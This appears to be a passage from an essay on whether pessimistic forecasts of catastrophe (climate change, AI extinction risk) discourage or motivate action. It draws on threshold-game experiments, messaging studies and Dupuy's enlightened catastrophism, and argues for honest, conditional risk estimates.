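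Groups in the experiment faced the 90% risk only if they missed the target, and those that reached it were completely safe. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to high stakes rather than hopelessness, and it doesn't show that people work harder when they believe a catastrophe is 90% likely. Someone who says that extinction is 90% likely usually means that it will probably happen even given what people will do to prevent it. To imitate that situation, the game would have to leave groups in danger after they had paid. If reaching the target had cut the risk only from 90% to 80%, each player could have expected to keep €4 whether everyone paid or nobody did.

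Cooperation is much harder when people don't know how much they must do to avert a catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that groups almost always avoided a simulated catastrophe when they knew the threshold they had to reach, even if they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. But cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was.

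A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose each of ten players will lose €15 unless the group contributes 150 units, which cost €1 each. If the others have contributed 149, a player who contributes the last unit spends €1 to avoid losing €15. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 units. Within that range, each unit lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the player who spends €1 on it. Each player therefore does better by leaving it to the others, even though they would all be better off if everyone contributed.

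Work on extinction risk probably more closely resembles the case where the threshold is uncertain, since nobody knows how much safety research is enough. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing none.

Groups in these games can also reach a point where success really is impossible. Milinski's six players could add at most €24 per round, so a group €80 short with three rounds left could no longer reach the target. People may give up well before that. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), players could tell each other how they felt and how they thought the game was going. This helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on determined free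 riders. The result suggests that people who are already willing to help benefit from hearing that others haven't given up.

### Gloomy messages and what people do

In surveys, people who think a problem can't be solved generally do less about it. Adam Mayer and Keith Smith reported in 2019 that people who believed climate change was unstoppable were less willing to change their behaviour or pay to limit it. In the same year, Jennifer Marlon and her colleagues found that Americans who doubted that people would do enough about climate change were more likely to support climate policies and take political action, while those who thought nothing could be done were less likely to.

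These results fit the distinction between lacking influence and merely facing bad odds, but they are correlations. Fatalism may make people inactive, or people who don't want to act may become fatalists because it excuses them. Campaigning could also make people notice how little others are doing.

Experiments avoid this problem by assigning messages at random. The largest, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues' *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A comparison group read a passage of literature instead.

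The gloomy message raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But it reduced the number of trees they earned by doing a tedious task. They searched pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each completed page paid for planting a real tree, up to eight. The message also lowered support for climate policies among people who weren't already fairly convinced that climate change was real.

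The message may have made people feel helpless, as Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest. Or people may have run out of patience or time, since the interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest. Adjusting for time removed only some of the negative effects, and we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. The message also described how bad climate change would be, not how unlikely people were to stop it, so this experiment too mostly tested the effect of high stakes.

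Good news can reduce effort as well. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found in 2016 that people who read about progress in limiting carbon emissions felt less at risk and less distressed, and were less motivated to help as a result. Telling people about their own carbon footprints doesn't seem to work either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) compared several strategies and found that this feedback, which environmental agencies often recommend, failed to change what people did.

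There is less evidence about AI. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people, which found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about it without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias. This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from other problems. But worrying more doesn't necessarily mean doing more, and the experiments didn't follow people for years to see whether those who thought extinction very likely worked harder or gave up.

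### Dupuy's proposal

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks people fail to prevent catastrophes because they don't really believe they will happen, even when they know the facts. He cites Henri Bergson, who recalled that before 1914 a European war had seemed to him both probable and impossible. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), Dupuy argues that we should treat a future catastrophe as if it were bound to happen, because only then will we take it seriously enough to prevent it.

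He illustrates this with a story by Günther Anders about Noah. Nobody listens to Noah's warnings, so he puts on mourning clothes and goes out into the street. When people ask who has died, he says that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build the ark, so that what Noah said will become false.

The obvious problem with the proposal is that if the warning works, the catastrophe doesn't happen, so it was never inevitable. Anyone who expects the warning to work therefore has no reason to believe it, and anyone who believes the catastrophe is certain has no reason to help prevent it. Dupuy knows this, and replies that we should picture a future in which people avoid the catastrophe "barring an accident". His model is nuclear deterrence, which depends on the constant possibility of war by mistake, because people wouldn't fear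 the weapons enough if deterrence were sure to work.

Dupuy insists that this lingering accident isn't an ordinary probability, but it is hard to see how else a decision-maker could treat it. A catastrophe that might happen by accident, and that people can make less likely, is simply a serious risk. If people ignore serious risks, that is a good reason to describe them vividly, but not to call them certain.

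The proposal also relies on the empirical claim that fear of a fixed disaster makes people act. Milinski's players responded to danger, but they could see exactly how to become safe. The 63-country study gives little support to the idea that a frightening message alone gets people to do effortful work.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of catastrophe can prove false because it prompts people to prevent the catastrophe. In an early example from the Bible, Jonah told the people of Nineveh that God would destroy their city in forty days. They repented and God spared them, which made Jonah angry. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might have misread the new year's date. Little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were mostly unnecessary.

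A forecaster can sometimes solve this problem by allowing for her own effect. Suppose that if she announces a risk of $f$, people will respond in a way that makes the actual risk

$$0.9 - 0.5f.$$

If a forecaster announces a 90% risk of catastrophe and people's reactions cut it to 45%, her forecast was wrong. If she announces 60% and the risk after people react is 60%, her forecast was accurate. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such an accurate public forecast exists as long as people's reactions don't change abruptly as the forecast changes. Nineveh's reaction to Jonah's warning did change abruptly. If the city repents only when it hears that destruction is more likely than not, and is then safe, no single number Jonah could announce would be accurate.

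The two villages present the opposite problem, because a forecast that the dam will fail and a forecast that it will succeed would each come true if everyone believed it. An honest forecaster therefore can't choose between them by asking which is true.

She can avoid both difficulties by giving conditional forecasts. "The flood will come unless both villages build, and a dam will stop it" is true whatever the villages decide. Similarly, she can give one estimate of extinction risk with a treaty and another without it. She should still give her overall estimate if asked, but she can say how much of it is a prediction about other people's choices.

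According to Vanderbilt University, Thorstad thinks that people who care about reducing existential risk would do well to stop arguing that the risk is already high, because this helps their opponents. He reasons that lasting danger makes the future less valuable. That argument is unlikely to sway listeners who care mostly about their own lives and their children's.

Even if a high estimate did weaken the case for action, that would be a poor reason to give a lower number than one believes. People use risk estimates to decide where to work and which laws to support, and someone who adjusts her estimates to motivate them is making those decisions for them. They may also find out and discount what she says next. The evidence that honest pessimism demoralizes people, or that exaggerating the danger motivates them, is too weak to justify these harms.
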